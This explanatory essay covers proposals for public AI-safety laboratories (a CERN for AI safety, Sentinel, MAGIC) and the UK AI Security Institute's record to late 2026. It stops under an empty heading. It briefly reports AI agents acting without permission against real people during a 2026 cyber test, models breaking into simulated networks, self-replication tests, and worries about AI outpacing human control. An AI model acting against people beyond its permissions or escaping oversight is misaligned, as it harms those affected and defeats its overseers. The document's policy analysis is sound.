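# Proposals for public AI laboratories devoted to safety: Sentinel, MAGIC and a CERN for AI safety

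## What is a safety-only public AI lab, and what did Gary Marcus ask for?

A few companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and also do much of the research on whether those models are safe. They choose which risks to study, they hold the models and training data that outside researchers would need, and a worrying result can stop them from launching a product. In 2023 several authors proposed that governments set up their own AI laboratories to make AI safe rather than to win the race to build it. The Tony Blair Institute wanted a British national laboratory called Sentinel. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis wanted a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus favoured a "CERN for AI safety", named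 after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

A safety-only public lab is a publicly funded laboratory whose mandate is to test, understand and control AI, not to advance its abilities for their own sake. Such a lab may still have to train models in order to study them. In a May 2023 Salon commentary, *Why we need a “Manhattan Project” for A.I. safety*, a sociologist proposed an international project of this kind and warned that it would become another force driving dangerous capabilities forward unless it stayed "laser-focused on safety and alignment".

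Such a lab does research and builds tools. It cannot forbid anything, unlike a regulator, which licenses, inspects and fines companies, and companies have to act on its findings only if a law requires it. It also differs from publicly funded university research, in which many groups each choose their own questions. The Salon commentator would have accepted a single air-gapped facility (one with no connection to outside networks) housing both researchers and hardware, grants to university labs, or cash prizes of up to a billion dollars. Only the facility is a laboratory in the sense meant by Marcus and the others.

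A public lab that builds models to compete with the companies' own is harder to distinguish from a safety-only lab, because people call that a "CERN for AI" too. People have also used the comparison with CERN in several ways that don't involve a plan for a safety-only lab. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) lists InvestAI, the European Union's programme of public investment in European AI, and ICAIN, a computing network that Switzerland launched, among the projects that have relied on it. *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026) applies the name to a scientific response to AI's advance into mathematics. The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) applies it to a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at Davos that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near.

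### The CERN analogy

Governments founded CERN in 1954, after Niels Bohr and other scientists lobbied for a joint laboratory to help rebuild European physics. In an analysis from about mid-2024, the London policy institute Chatham House counted 23 member states, which fund CERN jointly and each have one vote on its governing council. Its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers about a decade to design and build. Proponents of an AI version want to copy CERN's pooled funding, its sharing of equipment too costly for one state, and its open publication of results. Other features of CERN fit AI badly. It had no commercial rivals, so it never had to bargain for trade secrets or outbid a company for staff, and its results have little military use. Most leading AI companies are in the United States and China, and both governments treat the technology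 as a strategic asset.

The restriction to safety makes the commercial problem worse. CERN owns the best instrument in its field, but a lab that doesn't compete on capabilities probably won't own the best models, so it would depend on companies for access. Chatham House points out that the leading companies had only voluntarily promised access to selected researchers, and doubts how much such promises mean without legal requirements. Some tests might require the lab to have its own copy of a model, which could then leak from there too. Safety researchers who moved to a public lab would also no longer see what happens inside the companies, and some might not want to move if the most capable systems were elsewhere.

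An AI lab could, however, grow much faster than a collider, because it can add processors in modules. A treaty organisation with its own legal immunities is also better protected from political pressure than a national lab, and Chatham House thinks it might be well placed to negotiate access to several companies' models and compare them. But CERN does mostly pure science, and some of the harms of AI appear only when someone uses a system for a particular purpose, so a lab could miss them however good its equipment.

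### What Marcus proposed in 2017

GCSP credits Marcus with the first public call for a CERN for AI, which he made on 7 June 2017 at the AI for Good summit in Geneva. He was then a professor at New York University and had recently sold a machine-learning company to Uber. According to the rough transcript from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, he spent most of the talk on the weaknesses of AI at the time. He said deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had brought real progress in perception but little in language, reasoning or common sense.

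His proposal followed from three premises. Intelligence has too many components for any single lab to work out. AI should be a public good, but was on course to become the property of a company or a handful of people. And existing ways of organising research might not lead to the next generation of AI, because companies were focused on commercialising recent discoveries and academic labs worked too independently. TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017) quotes him praising CERN for "tackling problems that industry might otherwise neglect". MIT Technology Review's *How Can We Optimize AI for the Greatest Good, Instead of Profit?* (2017) similarly describes his idea as a place for work that neither industry nor academia would normally fund.

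Marcus developed the argument that summer in a *New York Times* op-ed, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted. Using machine reading as his example, he argued that a full solution would need advances in parsing sentences, connecting their content with other knowledge, and inferring what a writer leaves unstated, each a lifetime's work for a university lab. Google and Facebook had the resources, but the pressure of quarterly reports led them to focus on problems such as placing advertisements and screening videos. OpenAI, the largest "open" effort he could name, had about 50 staff. He therefore wanted an international mission "focused on teaching machines to read".

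In 2023 Marcus recalled that his focus in 2017 had been AI for medicine, not safety as such. He was right about safety, which he did not mention in the *New York Times* op-ed, but he mentioned medicine only as one of the grander projects that better AI might later make possible. He proposed a public lab to push AI's abilities past the limits of deep learning, which is close to the opposite of a safety-only lab as defined above.

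Marcus might not accept such a sharp line. In his May 2023 essay *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, he wrote that the point of his 2019 book with Ernest Davis was to show that current methods were not leading to AI that people could trust. If the trouble with AI is that it does not understand what it reads, then research into understanding is also safety research. But a machine that understands more can also do more, so a lab with that agenda could advance capabilities as fast as any company while its researchers believed they were working on safety.

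### The International Agency for AI

Six years later, Marcus wrote *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* with Anka Reuel, then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford. The article, published in *The Economist* on 18 April 2023, called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" International Agency for AI (Marcus and Reuel, 2023). The agency would look for both governance and technical solutions, with support from governments, large technology companies, non-profits, academia and the public.

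Marcus and Reuel gave examples of how the agency would combine policy and technical work. On misinformation, the policy staff might ask how to penalise people who spread it widely, while the technical staff built tools to measure how much there was, how fast it was growing and how much of it came from AI. On hiring, the agency would decide how to handle employers who put a candidate's file into a chatbot, and develop ways to audit the chatbot for bias. It would also keep experts on call for new developments such as AutoGPT, an early program that let amateurs chain AI systems together. Marcus and Reuel argued that the technical work needed independent funding because its commercial value was uncertain. This applied the 2017 argument to safety for the first time.

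They cited as precedents the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has the right to inspect nuclear sites, and the International Civil Aviation Organisation, which advises countries that still make their own laws. Neither is a research laboratory like CERN, whereas the agency they proposed was partly a laboratory and partly a regulator. The two roles were still being confused that May, when Marcus and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the US Senate. The Decoder reported that the international body they had in mind was likened "sometimes" to CERN and sometimes to the IAEA. Marcus (2023) separated the roles a month later in his written answers, *Replies to Senate Queries*. He asked for research funding for AI that could reason about human values, a national agency, a global agency to coordinate policy, and a review of large deployments like the US Food and Drug Administration's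 review of medicines. He did not ask for an international laboratory.

Which of the two a government builds matters in practice because they attract different objections. The Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* opposed the plan, arguing that a powerful government could monitor how people use AI and punish uses it had not approved. That is a serious objection to a body that penalises misinformation, but a much weaker one to a lab that measures misinformation and publishes the figures.

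In his June 2023 post *Two models of AI oversight*, Marcus welcomed British prime minister Rishi Sunak's call for both a CERN and something like an IAEA for AI, but feared that governments would let the big technology companies write the rules. The agency he proposed, with "guidance and buy-in" from those companies, faced the same risk. By contrast, CERN's members are states, and no company has a vote on its council.

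Reuel went on to work on the regulatory half. Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) proposed that an international body certify whole jurisdictions against minimum AI standards, and that states restrict exports of specialised hardware to uncertified jurisdictions. The plan did not require a laboratory. In July 2026, as UN meetings on AI took place in Geneva, *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) renewed the call for an agency.

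### A CERN for AI safety

Marcus applied the CERN idea to safety in a blog post in late October 2023, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit. He repeated two reasons from 2017, that some problems in AI may be too complex for individual labs and that they may be of too little financial interest to companies like Google and Meta. He added that every large technology company was by then making some effort on safety, but that their combined work "hasn't yielded all that much". He wrote that nobody could guarantee that a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would stick to facts or that users would not jailbreak it (talk it out of its safeguards), and that no system could reliably predict the harm its own advice might do. He thought Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written set of principles, was the cleverest idea available but still inadequate.

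These failures support his first reason better than his second. A chatbot that invents facts is a worse product, and its maker has a strong commercial reason to fix it, so the fault more likely persisted in 2023 because it was hard to fix than because companies neglected it. The profit argument is stronger where the benefit goes to people who are not customers. Examples include the misinformation tools of April 2023 and others mentioned by Chatham House that proponents expect companies to undersupply, such as shared robustness tests and auditing tools.

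Marcus's argument about size has also become dated. In 2017 he thought that university labs were too small and that company labs were large enough but badly motivated. By 2024, Chatham House judged that company research had far outpaced what the public sector could do. A public lab could hardly claim to be bigger than the companies, so it would have to justify itself by what it studied and whom it answered to.

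Marcus backed a CERN for AI safety "so long as we balance the portfolio of risks". He thought the coming summit was concentrating on machines that might one day escape human control. He considered that risk legitimate, but he wanted equal attention to what criminals and terrorists could do with existing models, and pointed to the deepfakes in Slovakia's recent election and the more than 60 elections due in 2024. Covering both kinds of risk would give the lab a very wide mandate. Election deepfakes and the control of AGI call for different staff, equipment and partners, and he did not say how the lab should divide its money between them.

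Marcus's proposal was less definite than Sentinel or MAGIC. In his post, he also didn't specify the lab's budget, site, members or powers, whether it would train its own models, or how it would get access to companies' models. Earlier, after the Senate hearing, he had told TechCrunch only that whatever came of it should be global, neutral and "presumably nonprofit".

### Marcus's position in 2026

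In the summer of 2026 Marcus took up the idea again, this time without safety as its purpose. He was responding to Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are free to download, and which he judged largely on a par with the best American models. *China has all but caught up* listed seven things the US government might do. Marcus preferred the last, which was to stop trying to win the AI race and build a CERN for AI as a global public good directed at medicine and science. A speech by China's president, Xi Jinping, had persuaded him that Beijing might be willing to discuss this. He quoted his 2017 op-ed in support, but left out the words about teaching machines to read and dated the Geneva talk to 2016, a year too early.

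Two other suggestions in the post would affect how a public lab could get access to frontier models. The first was for the government to buy OpenAI and Anthropic cheaply and turn them into national laboratories, which accredited scientists could compete to use. Marcus himself acknowledged that a government that owned the models and the data might use them for mass surveillance. The second was to outlaw closed AI and make every developer share its weights, designs and training data with accredited researchers. A safety lab would then no longer depend on companies' goodwill, but there would be many more copies of each model to guard.

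By the autumn his public advocacy focused on regulation. In PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), broadcast on 29 September, he responded to a meeting that day between President Trump and technology executives. A week later, Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026) reported his view that the White House's safety frameworks were insufficient and that AI would cost lives.

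## What would Sentinel have done, and how much of it did Britain build?

A few months before Marcus's post on a CERN for AI safety, former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and former Conservative leader William Hague published a more detailed plan. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), which Blair's institute released on 13 June 2023, proposed a national laboratory to "test, understand and control" AI and gave it the placeholder name Sentinel.

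Blair and Hague thought a government could not regulate something it did not understand and could not predict, and most frontier research took place in American companies, which also employed most of the people able to do it. They added that competition made safety a lower priority for companies, and that a company controlling very advanced AI might become more powerful than a state. They thought many of the leading companies had behaved responsibly so far, but did not want to rely on this continuing.

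### The laboratory's work

Sentinel's main job would be to find ways to interrogate and interpret advanced systems, starting with the most capable ones of the day. Its researchers would develop evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) and work out how to control and contain the systems while devising ways to regulate them. They would also decide which evaluations to keep secret, because a published test may be in a model's training data, and the model could then pass it without being safe.

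The laboratory would also keep Britain and its partners informed about the frontier of AI. Blair and Hague imagined it judging whether "super-intelligent" abilities were likely within two years, and helping to coordinate a slowdown. Its staff would need to know nearly as much about building models as the companies did, but they were to assess the frontier rather than push it further "absent safety improvements". Under that wording, Sentinel could apparently have advanced AI's abilities as long as safety advanced too.

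Sentinel would have needed that room for its other objective, inventing new kinds of algorithm. Blair and Hague worried that companies were concentrating on large language models because these were the easiest to commercialise. They wanted the state to fund designs that people could interpret and control, and that might offer similar abilities more safely if scaled up. Marcus had made a similar complaint about industry in 2017, and their remedy, like his, might advance capabilities as well as safety.

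Sentinel would at first rely on companies' voluntary pledges to hand over code and other details of their models. Blair and Hague thought the law might require this later, if enough countries supported the approach. Participating governments could also refuse to buy models above a certain level of capability until Sentinel had evaluated them. To encourage companies to cooperate, Sentinel might offer them public data for training new models, though this would be in tension with its mandate not to push the frontier.

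### Four conditions and a replacement for the Turing Institute

Blair and Hague set four "red lines" and thought the laboratory would probably fail if the government crossed them.

The first was money, and their yardstick was DeepMind's budget of roughly £1 billion a year, mostly for salaries and computing, before it merged with Google's other main AI group. They preferred no laboratory to one too small to matter globally. Sentinel would also need the legal freedoms of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder that the government had exempted from much of its usual procedure, so that it could hire and make deals quickly. Its leader should be a technical expert, such as the head of a frontier company's laboratory. It would also need tight security to stop dangerous models from leaking and to contain dangerous systems while staff studied them.

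Part of the money would come from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Blair and Hague wanted to wind down its AI work and leave it to concentrate on digital twins, which are computer models of physical objects and systems. They argued that it had failed to keep Britain at the cutting edge, and that lack of money did not fully explain this, because Mila, a publicly funded institute in Montreal, had achieved a lot with relatively little. They also cited Mila as evidence that a public laboratory could do first-rate research. Mila's success on a small budget fits poorly with a yardstick of £1 billion a year, but a modest budget is probably enough to produce good algorithms and not enough to buy the computing power to train and examine the largest models.

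### "Regulation is research"

Blair and Hague thought AI regulators would lack the settled knowledge that most regulators can rely on, because nobody could yet reduce the models to laws and theories, and people kept finding new abilities in models already on sale. A rule might miss what researchers discovered a year after it was written. They concluded that "regulation is research; research is regulation", and that one programme should do both. Sentinel would advise on the rules, and Britain would set up an AI regulator alongside it in the medium term.

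The argument shows that an AI regulator needs researchers close by, but not that the same body should invent the tests and advise on the rules. A laboratory that did both might be slow to admit that its own tests were poor.

Sentinel was also meant to become international. Britain would begin work before any allied countries had agreed to join, and they could join without paying a premium. Within five years the laboratory was to become the "brain" of an international regulator similar to the IAEA. Blair and Hague also described it as loosely resembling a CERN for AI, so their plan combined the IAEA and CERN models, which people had confused at the Senate hearing the month before.

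### The Taskforce

The AI Security Institute (AISI) resembles Sentinel, but the dates don't support the idea that it came directly from the plan. The government launched AISI's predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million in April 2023, two months before the report came out. Blair and Hague knew of the taskforce and treated it as separate from Sentinel. They thought it should spend its early months looking for opportunities and promote the use of AI as well as its safety.

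The Taskforce's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, arrived only in June. That spring he had suggested that governments confine the riskiest AGI research to a secure "Island". Under him the Taskforce concentrated on evaluating risks, so it came to look more like Sentinel than like the taskforce that Blair and Hague had recommended. The report may have influenced that choice, but Hogarth had his own reasons for it.

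| | Sentinel, as proposed in June 2023 | Taskforce, September 2023 | AISI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Comparable to DeepMind's £1 billion or so a year | £100 million of initial funding | An extra £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| Place in government | Freedoms like ARIA's | Part of a ministry, under Treasury controls | Part of the same ministry |
| Leadership | A technical expert | An investor as chair, a machine-learning professor as research director | Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell |
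| Access to models | Company pledges, perhaps law later | Company promises | Company promises |
| Role in regulation | Adviser to a British regulator, then core of an international one | Evaluates risks | Evaluates risks and drafts standards for the G20 |
| Other countries | Can join as members | Not members | Can draw on its expertise |

Hogarth had to recruit almost from nothing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the Taskforce, employed about 1,500 civil servants, but when he arrived only one was a frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, in its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) counted more than 50 years of collective experience among its researchers, some of whom had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft. Its October report raised the figure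 to 150 years. This total measures hiring rather than results, since it grows with every experienced person who joins. Still, it shows that an ordinary ministry could attract such people without the special legal freedoms that Blair and Hague thought necessary, at least in a year of intense public interest in AI.

In other respects the Taskforce worked under normal rules. DSIT's most senior civil servant answered for its spending, the Treasury applied the same controls as elsewhere, and staff had to follow the department's policy on conflicts of interest. Blair and Hague had wanted the head of the Taskforce to report directly to the prime minister, but Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the science secretary.

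The Taskforce wanted a neutral third party to do the technical evaluations so that companies weren't "marking their own homework". It brought in outside groups, including ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The security company Trail of Bits worked on cyber risks. The Taskforce also arranged computing power for its own researchers to adapt models and study their inner workings. For the frontier models, it relied on a commitment from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI to give it "deep model access".

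### AISI from 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit, Rishi Sunak's government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in funding. On 14 February 2025 DSIT renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would work on serious risks with security implications, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

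On 24 October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI to spend on testing, research and technical standards. Even if AISI spent it all in one year, it would be about an eighth of the DeepMind budget that Blair and Hague had used as their yardstick, and frontier companies have become far more expensive to run since then. By that measure, Britain crossed their first red line. That doesn't necessarily mean AISI failed, because evaluating a model costs much less than training one.

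AISI's tests suggest that a smaller laboratory can produce findings of wide interest. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It then built harder simulations in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives results for the hardest, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the results don't show how the public versions would do against a company's security team.

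The AI Security Institute's record on containment is less good. Its *Incident Report* describes how some AI agents acted without permission against real people and organisations during a cyber test in July 2026.

### Access to models in 2026

The promises of 2023 held for about three years. In early September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to AISI, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. AISI had never before missed the pre-release evaluations of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

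Later that month the problem spread to OpenAI. The White House wanted the US to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, "because they're American companies", Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI would keep its pre-release access, according to Stan (2026) in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

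So AISI lost access for only weeks, and by December it was publishing results on versions of OpenAI's newest models with the safeguards removed. But it had no legal right to insist on access in the meantime. Blair and Hague had foreseen that companies might need to be compelled, but not that Washington would make a rival claim, since they expected the American government to hesitate to do public-sector AI research at all. A British law might have solved only part of this problem, because American companies would still have had to weigh it against the wishes of their own government.

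### Doubts about independence and powers

The change of name in 2025 made some critics doubt the institute's purpose. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, pointed to AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. It saw this as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, as AI companies were also moving into national security work, and warned that the models' cyber vulnerabilities could make such uses dangerous.

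Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, defended the institute by telling Parliament that the government's hopes for AI-led growth depended on mitigating the risks (Kyle 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Some people feared that the institute would now study only criminals and hostile states. Kyle replied in *Letter AI Security Institute* that risks might also come "from the models themselves", citing the International AI Safety Report led by Yoshua Bengio. AISI's later work supports his reply, since its directors wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 about losing control of AI. That work does not address AI Now's objection about defence.

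There are also doubts about how close the government is to the companies. A UK parliamentary committee wrote to express concern that Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA and a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a global lobbying role. Clifford had been vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board in 2023. The October 2026 package also included a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive £100 million from the state and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models. AISI does not receive the credits, but they give the government, which runs AISI, another reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models AISI tests. However, AISI has published results that those companies might not have chosen to publicise, including how easily OpenAI's models break into networks.

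Parliament has also had trouble arranging to meet AISI. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had left a request for a meeting in July unconfirmed for almost two months. Sentinel might have been even harder to hold to account. Its freedom from normal procedure would have meant somewhat less oversight, whereas DSIT's ministers must answer to Parliament for what AISI does.

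On powers, the letter that mentioned Clifford asked whether voluntary commitments from frontier companies were still enough after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour had promised "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* argued that the promise had rested on hypothetical AI abilities when Labour made it, but that models such as Mythos had since made it urgent.

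At a parliamentary hearing on 30 November, the MP Liam Byrne asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whether the companies would really accept the government's principles. He noted that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its safety work. Burnham replied that people at the leading companies, including Anthropic, had themselves told him that intervention was needed (transcript published in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). This is some evidence of goodwill, but a company can want rules for its whole industry and still withhold a particular model or document when disclosure would harm its interests.

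### The November letter and the Manchester Compact

Burnham had come to the hearing with a letter from AISI, dated 29 November. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) set out the growing risks as AISI saw them. Companies were using AI to build their next models, and there was evidence that this was speeding up development. The directors said it was highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They believed, again with high uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

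In the letter, they wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to the extract in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The newspaper also attributed to the letter the remark that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", but the transcript shows that Burnham said this himself.

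Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to give the government a trusted assessment of where frontier AI was heading, and the letter comes close to that. Sentinel was also supposed to help coordinate a slowdown if one was needed, but AISI could only brief a prime minister, who then had to persuade other governments.

Burnham's plan for doing so is a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

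- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told the hearing that the independent experts might work inside the companies' laboratories. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and asked AISI to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami.

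This task brings AISI closer than before to being the "brain" of an international regulator. But no regulator will enforce the standards, and the compact does not yet exist. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a Chatham House commentary, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can use its presidency to lead on global guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China. The dispute over access in September suggests that even Washington's support is uncertain. Blair and Hague's five years end in June 2028, about seven months after the G20 leaders are due to meet in Britain.

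### The parts that Britain never built

Britain never made the laboratory international. Other governments can learn from AISI and may use its methods, but they don't help fund or govern it. In the coalition Blair and Hague had in mind, they would have done both. Britain also didn't create an AI regulator for AISI to advise, so only the research half of the joint programme of research and regulation exists. The Taskforce began with its own funding, and the government did not close the Turing Institute's AI work to pay for it.

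The Taskforce and AISI also never made the search for safer kinds of algorithm a main purpose, and have mostly studied models that companies had already built. This makes AISI less ambitious than Sentinel but easier to keep to a safety mandate, since its staff have little occasion to invent a more capable kind of AI. ARIA came closer to searching for safer algorithms with Safeguarded AI, a programme that aimed to give mathematical guarantees about how an AI system would behave.

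## How would MAGIC have worked?

MAGIC would have been the only institution legally allowed to train the most powerful models. Blair and Hague intended Sentinel to study the companies' models while the companies kept building them.

Ian Hogarth had sketched a similar arrangement in April 2023, two months before he became chair of the Taskforce. He had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, and what he saw worried him. *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023) describes a thought experiment called the Island. Anyone building "God-like" AI would have to do it in a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks, and all other attempts would be illegal. Companies could sell the results outside the Island only after researchers had proved them safe. Hogarth cited CERN as a precedent for taking the profit motive out of risky research.

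Six months later, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a similar institution in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Jason Hausenloy was at an international school in Singapore, Andrea Miotti at the AI company Conjecture and Claire Dennis at Princeton. They wanted MAGIC to be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

The MAGIC proposal argued for a monopoly partly because of timing. Other plans relied on auditing a model after a company had trained it, which might be too late if the model's abilities grew quickly during training. The proposal pointed out that governments don't wait for someone to engineer a biological weapon before they control it. Overseers would need to watch every large training run and abort it at the first sign of danger, so the proposal concluded that all such runs had to happen in one place. That doesn't quite follow, because governments could station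 inspectors at several companies. But those companies would still be racing each other, which the monopoly was also meant to stop.

### The ban on everyone else

MAGIC would have been the only body in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of computing power. Member countries would have ordered cloud-computing providers to block larger training runs on their territory. Hausenloy and his co-authors thought this would need no new domestic monitoring, since providers already track the size of their customers' jobs for business reasons. That may be true of companies that rent out their computers, but a company like Google, which trains models in its own data centres, would have had to police itself. Members would also have had to verify one another's enforcement, which, according to a footnote, might require physical access to data centres.

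To make the ban last, members would keep a directory of advanced AI chips, which anyone outside a few sanctioned entities could then buy without being tracked. They would refuse to export the chips, the designs or the manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The proposal focused on controlling compute because chips are physical and easy to detect, whereas data and algorithms are not. Another reason was that few actors could gather enough compute to train a leading model. The proposal quoted an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim of fewer than 100, and probably about 30.

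The MAGIC proposal included two limits on the computation used in a training run. A run that reached the lower one, the "Frontier Threshold", would face closer monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits by the country where it took place. A run that reached the higher "Horizon Threshold" would be prohibited by default. The suggested figure for the higher limit was 10^24 FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications), but no figure was given for the lower one.

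### What a limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow

For a large language model, a common estimate of training compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two are used to make a prediction, and four to calculate how the parameter should change.

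A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, the size of Meta's largest Llama 2 model from 2023, needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is just under the limit, so any company could train it. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model from 2024, needs about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 38 times the limit, so only MAGIC could train it.

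The limit was strict compared with actual regulations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares it with the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and with President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. MAGIC would have banned a model trained with a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

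A fixed limit on compute also becomes looser every year, because better algorithms get the same performance from less compute. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. They used models from 2012 to 2023, so the present rate may differ.

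If the limit had fallen at that pace from October 2023 to keep out models of the same ability, the 70-billion-parameter model would have exceeded it after about two months. By December 2026 the limit would be about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/27 of the original. At the slowest rate in the range it would be about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and at the fastest about 5 × 10^21.

Hausenloy and his co-authors expected to lower the limit over time. They acknowledged that compute might become a poor proxy for ability, and that a threshold might become unworkable as advanced models got smaller and cheaper. Lowering the limit would keep the rule up to date but make it harder to enforce, since many more than 30 actors can afford a run of 4 × 10^22 FLOP. Each cut would also outlaw work that had been legal a few months earlier, including some with no connection to AGI.

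### Inside the facility

MAGIC's researchers would start by experimenting with models at about the level of GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. They would try to match existing abilities with designs that they could interpret, keep within known bounds and prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly make the models more capable. If they couldn't prove a model safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

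That rule could have stopped MAGIC at the first step. In *Taking control*, first written with Akash Wasil for Britain's AI Safety Summit, Miotti (2025) admits that AI experts do not know how to show that a powerful system is safe. Until someone found a way, a strict MAGIC could not have gone beyond the level of GPT-4. A less strict one would have had to decide how much evidence counted as proof, while its member states waited for the economic benefits.

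The MAGIC paper offered little evidence that safer designs exist, as it conceded. It mentioned "Cognitive Emulations", an attempt to build systems with predictable limits by imitating human reasoning, and the "Open Agency" model, which separates a system's picture of the world from its planning and action. It also argued from first principles that human-level systems need not cause extinction, because humans are such systems and have not caused it. But humans cannot copy themselves in minutes or think at many times their normal speed, so their record is weak evidence about machines that can.

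All these designs would carry a safety tax: they would give up some ability, speed or money in exchange for safety. The MAGIC proposal said outright that none could compete with a black-box system given more compute. In an open market, customers would therefore choose the unsafe product. Only a ban on competitors would let MAGIC accept this tax without losing to them.

Publishing the research could also be dangerous. If MAGIC learned how to get GPT-4's abilities from a much smaller black-box model, a company could apply the same method to its largest model and get something far stronger. MAGIC would therefore have vetted its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries, which would have made it much less open than CERN.

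MAGIC's computers would be isolated from the internet, and its scientists would work in separate compartments, each knowing only part of the project. They would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and could go to prison for disclosing secrets. Non-compete clauses would bar them from similar AI work after they left. The suggested site was a neutral country such as Singapore, which has technical expertise and good relations with both the United States and China.

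The MAGIC proposal cites the Manhattan Project as evidence that a large organisation can keep a secret, since the project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and the American military concealed its nature from 1942 to 1946. It is a poor example because, although the project kept the bomb from the public, Soviet spies inside it passed on the design. MAGIC would have to keep its secrets from foreign governments too. Stolen software would also be more useful to a thief than stolen bomb designs, because using it requires no uranium.

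The paper acknowledged that putting safety research in one place and keeping it secret could slow it down, and that a variety of groups and approaches would probably make faster progress. As an alternative, it suggested a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, though this would make security harder. In another variant, outside users would use a central "compute bank" remotely under supervision.

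### Members and benefits

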